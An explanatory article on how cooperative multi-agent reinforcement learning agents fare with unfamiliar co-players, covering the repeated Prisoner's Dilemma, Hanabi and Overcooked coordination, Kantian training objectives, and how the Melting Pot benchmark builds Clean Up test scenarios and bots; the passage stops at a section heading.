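# Testing whether cooperative agents still cooperate well with co-players they have never met

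## Mixed-motive games and the problem of the unfamiliar co-player

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so both cooperation and exploitation can benefit a player. Villagers who share a fishery or maintain an irrigation channel are playing one. AI researchers train software agents on simplified versions of such games, and some of these agents learn to cooperate with their training partners. When a stranger joins, the same agents may keep working for a newcomer who only takes, or act against one who would have cooperated. Their training scores are poor predictors of either failure.

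### From two players to seven

The smallest example of a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they could have had. Their interests overlap because both prefer 3 points each to 1 each, but conflict because each would do best as the only defector.

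Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, give the general conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. The last inequality (6 > 5 here) means that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than they would by cooperating steadily, since each averages only 2.5 points a round.

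In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet round after round and know all the earlier moves. Each player can base its choice on what the other has done, so a defection that gains 2 points in one round may lose more than that in later rounds.

With more than two players, the conflict commonly takes one of two forms, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In a public goods dilemma, an individual makes a sacrifice to provide a shared resource, while in a commons dilemma, an individual gains by depleting one. Their definition of a many-player dilemma covers both, and requires that universal cooperation give each player a higher payoff than universal defection does, and a higher payoff than a cooperator gets when everyone else defects. Players must also be tempted to defect, either by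 "fear", where defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, or by "greed", where it has a higher payoff when many others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both fear and greed.

The running example is Clean Up, a public goods dilemma in the form of a small video game. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* version (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), seven players move around a map with an orchard and a river, and each earns 1 point for every apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, beyond a threshold, stops it. Any player can clean the river, but only at close range, so it has to leave the orchard and earns nothing while it cleans. Players can also fire a beam that removes anyone it hits from the game for 50 time steps. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time. This leaves five free to eat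 at any moment, and the conflict is over who cleans.

Hughes and colleagues introduced the game with five players and tested whether it is a dilemma. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the others a small group reward to encourage cleaning, and compared what the two groups earned. Free riders earned more than cleaners as long as somebody else cleaned. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a similar check, comparing policies that clean and eat with policies that only eat.

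Cooperating in Clean Up takes a long sequence of movements rather than the single choice of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is harder to tell whether an unfamiliar co-player is cooperating. A player standing in the orchard may be a free rider, or it may have just come back from cleaning the river.

### Policies, rewards and training

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's policy as a probability distribution over its next action, given what it has observed and done so far. An agent's return is its expected total reward from one play of the game. In Clean Up, the total reward is the number of apples the agent eats. The per-capita return is the average return across players.

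Reinforcement learning is the usual way to obtain a policy. The agent acts and receives observations and rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Nobody programs the agent to cooperate. In self-play, the agent's co-players during training are copies of itself or agents that learn alongside it.

Two further design choices are easy to confuse. A shared policy is one policy, usually one neural network, that controls every player during training. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes this as a standard way to speed up learning; in one of its agents the network also receives a number for the seat it is playing, which leaves some room for players to specialise. Prosocial training changes the reward instead. Each of the N agents learns from the group's average,

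(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N,

where it would otherwise learn from its own reward rᵢ.

Suppose one player in Clean Up spends its time working at the river and eats nothing, which lets the other six eat 70 more apples. It gets 0 if trained on its own reward, but 10 under prosocial training, which rewards each agent with the group's average. Sharing a network is separate from sharing reward. Seven copies of one network can each be rewarded only for their own apples, and seven agents with separate networks can all train on the group's average. Hughes and colleagues gave their basic agents separate policies and individual rewards, and these agents failed to reach good outcomes for the group. The researchers also warn that rewarding the group may not fix this because of the "lazy agent problem", in which an agent that collects the common reward while others work has little reason to learn to work.

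### Four fixed strategies and Axelrod's tournaments

Tests of cooperation often use co-players with simple, known rules. Four such rules recur in the literature on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Always cooperate and always defect do what their names suggest. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects in every later round. Over ten rounds, with the payoffs above, the row player scores as follows.

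| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

No row is best in every column. Defection is the right answer to both unconditional strategies, and cooperation to both conditional ones, at least while nobody knows when the game will end. (A player who knew that round ten was the last could defect in that round alone and take 32 points from tit for tat.)

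So a newcomer needs to find out which strategy it is facing, but testing can lower its score. As long as the newcomer cooperates, always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger all behave the same way. A single trial defection is enough to tell them apart. The newcomer loses one point by trying this against tit for tat, because it scores 5 and then 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3. Grim trigger responds by never cooperating again.

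The two conditional rules, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, have identical rows in the table but lead to different outcomes after a mistaken defection. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round. Two grim-trigger players end up both defecting permanently and get 1 point each per round.

In 1980 Robert Axelrod, of the University of Michigan, ran the first large experiment with strangers, a tournament between submitted programs of this kind. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries, where Axelrod kept the match lengths secret so that nobody could exploit a known last round. Axelrod credited tit for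 tat's success to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives, does not try to outscore its partner, and is easy to understand.

These results depend more on the field of entrants than their fame suggests. Knight and colleagues recovered the original code of the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry won about 31 per cent; it plays much like tit for tat, but can break out of mutual retaliation and checks every 25 turns whether its opponent looks random or hostile. When the researchers flipped 1 per cent of moves at random, the average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit for tat dropped below tenth place. In a field of 272 strategies, many from later research, the best of Axelrod's 63 entries came sixteenth, and most of those above it were produced by automated training. Entrants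 to the second tournament already knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate well with it.

### Why a new co-player is a new environment

Leibo and colleagues observe that a program submitted to such a contest had to play with other people's submissions, so doing well already involved generalization. In machine learning, generalization means performance on cases that were absent from training. These are usually new images or maps, but here they are new co-players, and the map and rules can stay the same.

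To see why, take a game with two players and let the second one react only to the current state of the game. The rules fix T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the players take actions a₁ and a₂. The first agent does not control a₂. What it meets with in practice is

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

summed over the second player's possible actions, where π₂ is that player's policy. With a different π₂ the agent faces a different P, although T has not changed. In Clean Up, an agent that trained beside diligent cleaners has learned that apples keep growing while it stays in the orchard. Among free riders this is false, and nothing on the map shows it.

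Leibo and colleagues based Melting Pot, a suite of test games with held-out co-players, on this fact. Agapiou and colleagues warn that without such tests, researchers may think they are making progress while their agents merely overfit to one another's behaviour.

### Strangers who share the same goal

Much of the early evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from purely cooperative games, in which all players receive the same reward. In these games, a stranger can misunderstand others or be misunderstood, but has no motive to exploit anyone.

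Even this milder problem does not arise in the games where self-play had its great successes. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain the difference with two small games. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a game where both players get the same payoff, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points, but both get 1 when the partner blunders.

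They then tested the idea in a simplified form of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a computer model of human play. So did agents trained in a larger population, which might have been expected to adapt better. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agents had only ever used the upper pot, so an agent would wait there for soup while its human partner filled the lower one. With 60 real users, an agent trained with a model of human play beat both the self-play and population-trained agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of the two in the others. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

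Scores fell more sharply in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints about colour or rank to build five ordered stacks, worth at most 25 points in total. Partners who train together develop conventions, such as the hint "blue" meaning "play your leftmost card" (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023). *The Hanabi Challenge* paired agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but some scored practically nothing with any of the others. The scoring rule widened the gap, because a team that made too many mistakes got zero however many cards it had already played.

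Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, traced part of the difficulty of coordinating with unfamiliar partners to arbitrary choices between equally good options. For example, two people must pull the same one of ten levers without consulting each other. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on some 1-point lever, but a separately trained agent will probably have settled on another, and the expected score is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can single out. Self-play maximises the joint return J(π₁, π₂) of a pair of policies. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi, so a private code based on colour no longer helps.

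| Training method in two-player Hanabi | With own training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task of predicting whether a card is playable helped slightly more on its own than other-play did, and combining the two worked best. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. That self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used in training, so success with such similar partners is fairly weak evidence of success with people.

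The problem has been hard to solve, and research on it continues. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found that the scores of other-play agents still fell from 23.98 points to 17.36 with separately trained partners, though its own method narrowed the gap. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six training methods in Overcooked with 73 human participants, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in Hanabi and smaller games with several equally good conventions.

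All these remedies can assume that the partner wants to cooperate. Other-play assumes the most, because it models the stranger as the agent's own partner policy under different labels, working for the same score. A free rider in Clean Up differs from a cleaner in more than labels, since it may understand the other players perfectly well and still stay in the orchard to collect apples.

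## Why self-play and shared policies leave behaviour toward strangers undetermined

An agent's training score depends only on what happens in its training games. Once all the players in self-play cooperate, how the agent would respond to a defection no longer affects its score.

### Histories that training never reaches

Let p be a shared policy, and let R(p, …, p) be the average return per player when everyone follows it. Training p for the benefit of all its copies means maximising

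J(p) = R(p, …, p) = Σ P(h | p) · r(h),

summed over every complete game h that the rules allow. P(h | p) is the probability that copies of p produce that game when they play together, and r(h) is the average total reward per player in it.

A second policy, q, could make the same choices as p after every history (the record of play so far) that copies of p can produce, and different choices after all other histories. Copies of q would play the first round as copies of p do, so they would reach the second round with the same history, play it the same way, and so on to the end. Each complete game therefore has the same probability under either policy, so J(q) = J(p). If p always cooperates, a history that contains a defection has probability zero, so J does not depend on what p does after it. If p is slightly random, that probability is close to zero, and J depends only weakly on what p does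 next.

Even in a small game, self-play leaves most of a policy's behaviour undetermined. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a ten-round game has 349,525 histories after which a player may have to choose a move. Two copies of a policy that cooperate throughout encounter only ten of these. They earn 30 points each, the most two copies can earn, whatever the policy would do after the other 349,515.

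The table gives the points each row policy earns over ten rounds. It adds Pavlov to the four fixed strategies. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates in the first round and then whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The co-player in the last column plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in round one.

| | Copy of itself | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Tit for tat with a slip |
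|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Pavlov | 30 | 5 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 50 | 14 | 10 |

J measures only the first column, so it separates always defect from the other four policies, which all tie. Yet over ten rounds, a defector would score 50 points against always cooperate, 30 against Pavlov, and 14 against tit for tat or grim trigger.

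The same thing can happen in Clean Up. Suppose seven copies of a policy share the cleaning, so the river never stays dirty for long. If nobody else took a turn, one version of the policy would carry on cleaning alone, another would stop until somebody did, and a third would fire its beam at the players in the orchard. All three eat the same number of apples in training, because the other copies always take their turns.

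The same argument holds when the players do not share one network. With separate policies the score is R(p₁, …, p_N), which still does not determine how each agent behaves after a history that its own partners do not produce.

In zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). When such a game has two players, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least its equilibrium score against any opponent. In general games, according to the same survey, self-play may cycle without settling and can produce policies that are easy to exploit. Even when self-play settles, a mixed-motive game can have several equilibria whose policies treat strangers quite differently.

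### What decides the untrained responses

How an agent responds when a stranger defects depends on details of training that the final score doesn't show, above all whose reward each player learns from.

Sharing a policy does not by itself make training maximise J. Consider a single round in which each copy cooperates with probability x. The return per player is

J(x) = 1 + 3x − x²,

with slope 3 − 2x, which is positive for every x from 0 to 1. More cooperation always raises it. But a player that learns from its own reward takes the other copy's behaviour as given, and then the slope is −(1 + x), which is always negative. The difference between the two slopes, 4 − x, is what one player's cooperation is worth to the other. Prosocial training includes that benefit and individual reward leaves it out.

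In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could see what both players had done in the previous round. Agents that learned from their own rewards ended up always defecting, whatever had happened in that round, while those that learned from the average reward ended up always cooperating, even when the other player had just defected.

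The averaged reward is a better explanation of this result than inexperience with defection. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the average reward is 2.5, and it falls to 1 if the first player retaliates. A prosocial agent that meets a defector in training therefore learns to keep cooperating with it. Inexperience cannot explain the result, because the agents chose at random half the time during training and so met defections constantly.

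Random exploration is a poor remedy when the players share rewards. It makes J sensitive to what happens after a defection, but it favours the wrong policies for dealing with strangers. If one of two copies defects by mistake in round one, the average score over ten rounds is 29.5 for always cooperate, 27.5 for Pavlov, 25 for tit for tat and 13 for grim trigger. The most forgiving policy does best, which makes sense between cooperative copies because every defection is an accident, but a stranger may be defecting on purpose.

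The order of events in training also matters. Early on, partners still defect often, and an agent with its own reward may learn to retaliate, but that response can fade once the defections stop. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) trained agents to account for how their own actions change which moves are rewarding for the opponent. The agents learned something close to tit for tat, but they became less likely to retaliate after a defection once games had become uniformly cooperative. The researchers give this as one of two likely reasons why the learned rule was not pure tit for tat. Each policy had only five adjustable numbers, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so such drift does not require a large network.

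Neural networks add another source of arbitrariness because the same weights produce the agent's response to every history. An update made during a cooperative game therefore also changes what the agent would do after a betrayal. The agent may come to cooperate whatever it observes, or its response to an unfamiliar history may depend more on its random starting weights than on anything it has learned, and neither could be detected from J.

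### Why selfish learners often settle on defection

Agents that learn from their own rewards often fail to reach the cooperative policies in the table. At the start of training, both players move roughly at random, and neither responds to the other's last move. Against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless, defecting earns 1.5 points more per round than cooperating. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner rewards it later, and both players may learn to defect before either learns to reward cooperation.

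The experiments mostly support this. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes a test under favourable conditions, in which players remembered the previous round and began as though both had just cooperated. Self-play reliably produced cooperation only when the payoffs made cooperating the better move whatever the other player did, so there was no dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could remember a whole 100-round game. These agents also fell into mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, but not when they trained with a varied pool of opponents.

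However, self-play does not always lead to mutual defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) analyses Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each move in each situation. Both players use the same table of estimates and remember one round. Only three policies can be stable in this setting: always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. If the starting estimates are high enough, within certain limits, learning moves from always defect to Pavlov. If the players move entirely at random, the only stable policy is always defect.

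Tit for tat is missing from the list because a player patient enough not to start the alternating defections that follow a slip also does better to end them by letting one defection pass. Pavlov's place depends on the payoffs. It requires

γ > (T − R) / (R − P),

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of the next round's reward relative to the present one and has to be below 1. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 the right-hand side is exactly 1, so Pavlov drops out. One defection against it gains 2 points now and costs 2 in the next round, after which both players cooperate again.

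All three policies are also subgame-perfect equilibria under the paper's conditions. This means that after any history, even one that normal play never reaches, no player could gain by deviating from the policy. But this assumes that the other player follows the equilibrium policy from that point on, which a stranger may not do.

Agents trained selfishly often face partners who defect, and each agent bears the loss itself. Prosocial training tends to remove this experience. Selfish agents may therefore know how to stop being exploited, even if they have learned little else, but they lack experience of sustained cooperation. An agent that always defects scores 14 points against a tit-for-tat stranger, when it could have scored 30 by cooperating, and it may never have discovered this in training.

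Leibo and colleagues say that agents can do well in their tests only if self-play has adequately explored behaviour similar to that of the background population. They attribute some of their prosocial agents' failures against defectors to a lack of such exploration.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

J puts a number on a familiar moral question: what if everyone acted like this? The economist John Roemer has built a theory of cooperation on it. In *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015), each player in a symmetric game asks which action it would most like all players to take. An action E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

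V(E*, …, E*) ≥ V(E, …, E) for every action E,

where V is a player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the answer is to cooperate. Roemer does not assume altruism, since each player wants the best result for itself and changes only how it compares the options. A Nash optimiser regards the other players as part of the environment, as Roemer puts it elsewhere, whereas a Kantian optimiser regards them as part of the action.

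People reason in a similar way about some moral problems. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied acts that harm nobody when a few people do them but harm everyone when many do, such as catching more fish than a lake can sustain. In 77 per cent of responses to such cases, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a convincing reason why the act was wrong. In only 20 per cent did they accept that it had harmed someone. The researchers think the underlying question is what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, not what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that does not make it wrong to become one. In their other experiments, participants judged one person's act knowing that the others who were tempted would not do the same, so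 they were using the question as a standard for judging conduct and not to predict what others would do.

A major advantage of J as a training objective is that it excludes policies that succeed only because other players behave differently. In Clean Up, a free rider can do very well among players who clean, but a group of seven free riders soon runs out of apples. Optimising against other players without this check can produce similar policies. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) reports that when its method omitted self-play, the agents learned policies resembling extortion, which exploit an opponent's interest in responding rationally, and did not cooperate with their own copies. Computing J reveals this defect immediately. When one developer controls every player, as with a fleet of identical agents, J is also the return that the fleet will get.

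Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this last case in a simulated fishery. Their algorithm, Kant-Q, updates an agent's estimates only on steps when all players have chosen the same action, so the agent learns what each action is worth if everyone takes it. Five such agents caught 120 tons of fish each over twelve months, while agents that learned independently from their own catches emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. The results were the same with 200 agents. These results depended on a shared random seed that made all the Kant-Q agents try the same action at once. When five Kant-Q agents explored independently, their actions rarely matched and the average catch was 50 tons.

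The weakness of J is that it assumes everyone adopts the policy. A Kant-Q agent paired with a player that always defects gets no updates for cooperating, because the two never cooperate on the same step. Its choice then depends on the arbitrary initial value of its estimate for cooperation. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the agent neither detects nor punishes the defector, and suggest testing whether the other players reason in the same way and playing a best response if they do not. Their algorithm universalises only single actions, and they leave open how to universalise whole policies such as tit for tat.

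Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, work out how much the assumption can lower a player's payoff in a two-player public goods game. Their Kantian player accepts a pair of contributions only if it would not prefer to scale both up or down by the same factor. Suppose each unit contributed gives both players 1 point, and a player who contributes x units loses x²/2 points. Two selfish players contribute 1 unit and earn 1.5 points each, and two Kantians contribute 2 units and earn 2 points each. In a mixed pair, the Kantian contributes about 1.62 units and earns 1.31 points, less than the 1.5 it would have earned by being selfish, while its partner earns 2.12.

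Sloev and Lianos propose applying the Kantian test only to contributions above the selfish level. A selfish partner contributes nothing above that level, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the Kantian has no reason to give more either. Both earn 1.5, and two Kantians can still earn 2 each. This removes the exploitation and keeps the universalizing test, but it requires players to see each other's type, which strangers in Clean Up cannot do.

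A less demanding fix is to keep J as one requirement and add the return against a set of other policies, which is roughly what training with varied opponents does. Which policy does best then depends heavily on the set, as the five policies in the table show. Against defectors alone, always defect does best, with 10 points. Against reciprocators that slip once, always cooperate does best, with 27. Against an equal mix of the two, tit for tat does best, with an average of 17. If an equal share of unconditional cooperators is added, always defect does best again, with 23.3 points to tit for tat's 21.3. J then counts against always defect, because it scores 10 points against a copy of itself and tit for tat scores 30.

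## How a test scenario is built, and what each kind of co-player reveals

Self-play does not determine how an agent responds to strangers, so the direct way to find out is to test it with them. Melting Pot standardizes this test. Each scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects, rules and rewards) with a background population of bots that the agents under test never met in training. The agents under test, called the focal population, fill a fixed number of places in the game. The 2021 suite had about 85 scenarios, and the 2022 version has over 250.

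### From training to test

Training comes first, and Agapiou and colleagues say that "anything goes" as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. Researchers can run the substrate as often as they like, change the rewards, and let agents see one another's rewards and observations while they learn. Agents that come to rely on this extra information will do badly in the test, where they don't have it.

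Researchers have no access to the background population, and they do not know how many of the players will be their own agents. Since the agents already know the map and the rules, a score well below their training score suggests that the unfamiliar co-players caused the drop.

To set up a game, the testers fill each player's place with a separate random draw. Let f be the focal population and g the background population, each a probability distribution over policies. Then

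πᵢ ~ f if place i belongs to a focal player, and πᵢ ~ g if it belongs to a bot.

The bots' policies become part of the environment, as π₂ did in the earlier two-player formula. For the focal agents, Clean Up with three bots is in effect a new four-player game.

When the agent for each focal place is drawn separately, a division of labour that works very well in training can fail. Suppose training in Clean Up produces seven agents, two that always clean and five that always eat. Each agent appears once in every training game, so there are always two cleaners and the orchard flourishes. In the 2022 tests, however, the same agent can fill several places. With four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26 per cent. With seven focal places, it is about 9 per cent.

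Leibo and colleagues deliberately penalise this kind of fixed specialisation. Agents can still divide the labour, but they have to work out how during the game, for example by going to the river when nobody else is there.

The agents' network weights stay fixed during the test, so they cannot learn new policies. They can still adapt within a game, because the benchmark agents have a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. For example, an agent may stop helping a free rider after watching it for a while, but only if the policy it learned in training already does this.

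Watching a co-player also takes some effort, because in most substrates an agent sees only a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows in front of it, one behind and five columns to either side. An agent in the orchard may be unable to see the river, and one that turns away from another player soon loses sight of it.

### Resident, visitor and universalization modes

Leibo and colleagues explain the choice of modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or sell so well that they become the majority. Their share of traffic could even change overnight if a competitor recalled its cars. The company therefore needs cars that drive well in either situation, and it also has to consider what would happen if every car on the road behaved like one of its own.

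In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots. These scenarios test whether the habits a population developed in training survive when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, who have to fit in with whatever the bots do. The 2021 suite also has scenarios with equal numbers of each. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a competition held with the suite, explains that entrants had to prepare for both modes because many policies work when few players use them but fail when many do. For example, one agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm, but a whole group of them destroys it.

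Resident scores are a limited measure of how agents treat strangers. In an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, seven focal players are joined by one bot that always cooperates. If players pair up at random, each focal player meets the bot in only one encounter out of seven, on average. Agapiou and colleagues point out that most of the focal return in this scenario depends on how the seven treat one another. A lone visitor among seven bots, by contrast, earns its entire return from encounters with strangers.

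Universalization mode has no bots. The testers draw one focal policy and use it for every player, which measures that policy's J from the previous section. With the seven specialists above, five of the seven possible draws give a group in which nobody cleans, and the other two give a group in which nobody eats. Both groups earn almost nothing, although the original team did very well.

Researchers could include this mode in training because it needs no unfamiliar players. Leibo and colleagues therefore use it to diagnose failures and do not count it as a test of generalization when agents have trained on it. In Clean Up, it exposes both free riders and agents that are too altruistic. The 2022 set of Clean Up scenarios does not include it.

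### How designers make the bots

Making a bot takes three steps: specifying a behaviour, training it and checking the result.

The designer decides what the bot should do, then looks for a reward that will produce that behavior. The game software records events, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam, and the designer can reward a bot for any of them. To get a bot that only cleans the river, for instance, the designer can reward it each time it cleans. These rewards make the bot's task much easier than that of the focal agents, which have to learn from the pixels on their screens and the game's own reward.

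A conditional rule, such as cleaning only when others clean, is harder to express as a single reward. For these cases the designers train one network to pursue several simple goals on command, and then write a short script that chooses the goal. The script consists of instructions of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". In Clean Up it can activate the cleaning goal when enough other players are cleaning and the eating goal when they are not. The designers call such a bot a puppet. Its policy is a weighted mixture,

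π(a | x) = Σ α_z(e) · π_z(a | x),

summed over several basic policies π_z. Here x is what the bot has observed, a is an action, and e is the network's internal representation of the current goal. The weights α_z add up to 1 and depend on the goal, so a change of goal changes which basic policies control the bot. During training the goal switches at random intervals, and the bot earns reward for following whichever goal is active.

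Bots, like the agents they test, will have to play with strangers. The designers therefore train some of them alongside "free" bots, which receive the game's true reward and are likely to develop habits similar to a focal agent's. Training partners can also shape a bot's behavior indirectly. The aggressive bots in the Territory games had no special reward for fighting, but became aggressive because they trained alongside bots that did.

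The designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which each candidate plays with other fixed bots, some familiar and some not, and they reject any candidate that fails to do what it was trained for. This checks a bot's usual behaviour reasonably well, but it cannot cover every focal population the bot will later meet. For example, an "altruist" may clean much less than its label implies if the focal group keeps hitting it with their beams. When a score is surprising, researchers need to look at what the bots did in those games.

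### Clean Up as a set of tests

The Clean Up scenarios show how a designer can vary one game to expose different weaknesses. SC stands for scenario, and the numbers are from the 2022 version.

| Scenario | Focal players and bots | What the bots do | What works well | Which policies do badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 0 | 3 and 4 | Clean most of the time, whatever others do | Eating | Cleaning out of habit |
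| SC 1 | 4 and 3 | Eat and never clean | Cleaning together, then eating | Free riding; a division of labour that needs particular partners |
| SC 2 | 3 and 4 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200, and so on | Cleaning while the bots eat | Choosing a role from the opening and keeping it |
| SC 3 | 3 and 4 | The same, but eat first | Cleaning while the bots eat | Lasting retaliation for the slow start |
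| SC 4 | 6 and 1 | Cleans when at least two others do | Two players starting to clean | Free riding |
| SC 5 | 5 and 2 | Clean when at least three others do | Three players starting to clean | Free riding; giving up too early |
| SC 6 | 6 and 1 | Cleans when at least three others do | Three players starting to clean | Free riding; giving up too early |
| SC 8 | 6 and 1 | As in SC 4, but cleans for at least the first 200 steps | Joining in before it stops | Free riding, though at a lower cost |

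In SC 0, four altruists already keep the river clean, so a focal player that helps them gives up apples for no benefit. Eating is the right choice even for the group, because the altruists rarely eat and the apples would otherwise go to waste. A committed free rider also passes this test but fails SC 1, where nobody cleans unless the focal players do. A good solution in SC 1 is for all four focal players to clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the three free riders can eat them and plenty remain when the cleaners return to the orchard.

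An agent could pass both SC 0 and SC 1 without paying any attention to other players, just by cleaning when the river is dirty and eating when it is clean. That is a sensible policy in Clean Up, but passing with it shows little about whether the agent can tell a cooperator from a free rider.

The turn-takers in SC 2 and SC 3 are harder to handle because their early behaviour is misleading. In SC 2 they clean for the first 200 steps. If a focal agent responds by deciding to eat for the rest of the game, the river will start filling with pollution as soon as the bots switch to eating. In SC 3 the bots eat first, so for 200 steps they are indistinguishable from free riders. Leibo and colleagues, whose 2021 version had turns of 250 steps, warn that a population with something like a grim trigger will treat this as defection and retaliate. If it stops cleaning for good, or keeps firing at the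 bots, it misses the point at which they would have taken over the cleaning. The two scenarios differ only in whether the bots clean or eat first, so a large gap between an agent's scores in them is good evidence that it puts too much weight on first impressions.

The reciprocators in SC 4 to SC 6 make the focal players contribute first. The bot in SC 4 cleans only while at least two others do. Apples grow fastest with two players cleaning, so an agent may have learned in training to return to the orchard whenever it sees a third cleaner. If so, when the bot joins two focal cleaners, one of them leaves. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, so the number at the river drops from three to one. Leibo and colleagues describe this failure for a bot with the same threshold in the 2021 suite, where the best available solution was to accept three cleaners.

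For SC 4, Agapiou and colleagues instead recommend that one focal player clean beside the bot. This fits the bot's rule only if the bot keeps cleaning for a while after the second focal player leaves.

SC 6 differs from SC 4 only in the threshold, which rises from two to three. The designers call the SC 6 bot "suspicious". A population that regularly sends two agents to the river will get help in SC 4 but not in SC 6. It may still do well in SC 6, since two cleaners are enough for the fastest growth and only one idle bot shares the apples. A low score in SC 6 is therefore more informative than a high one, which a population can get without ever getting the bot to clean.

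With two suspicious bots, as in SC 5, three focal players have to start cleaning. Once both bots join in, each counts the other towards its threshold, so two focal cleaners are enough to keep both bots cleaning. In SC 8, the bot starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps whatever the focal players do, which makes it "nice" in Axelrod's sense that it does not defect first. A population that does badly in SC 4 but well in SC 8 can maintain cooperation with a stranger but has trouble starting it.

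### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a map

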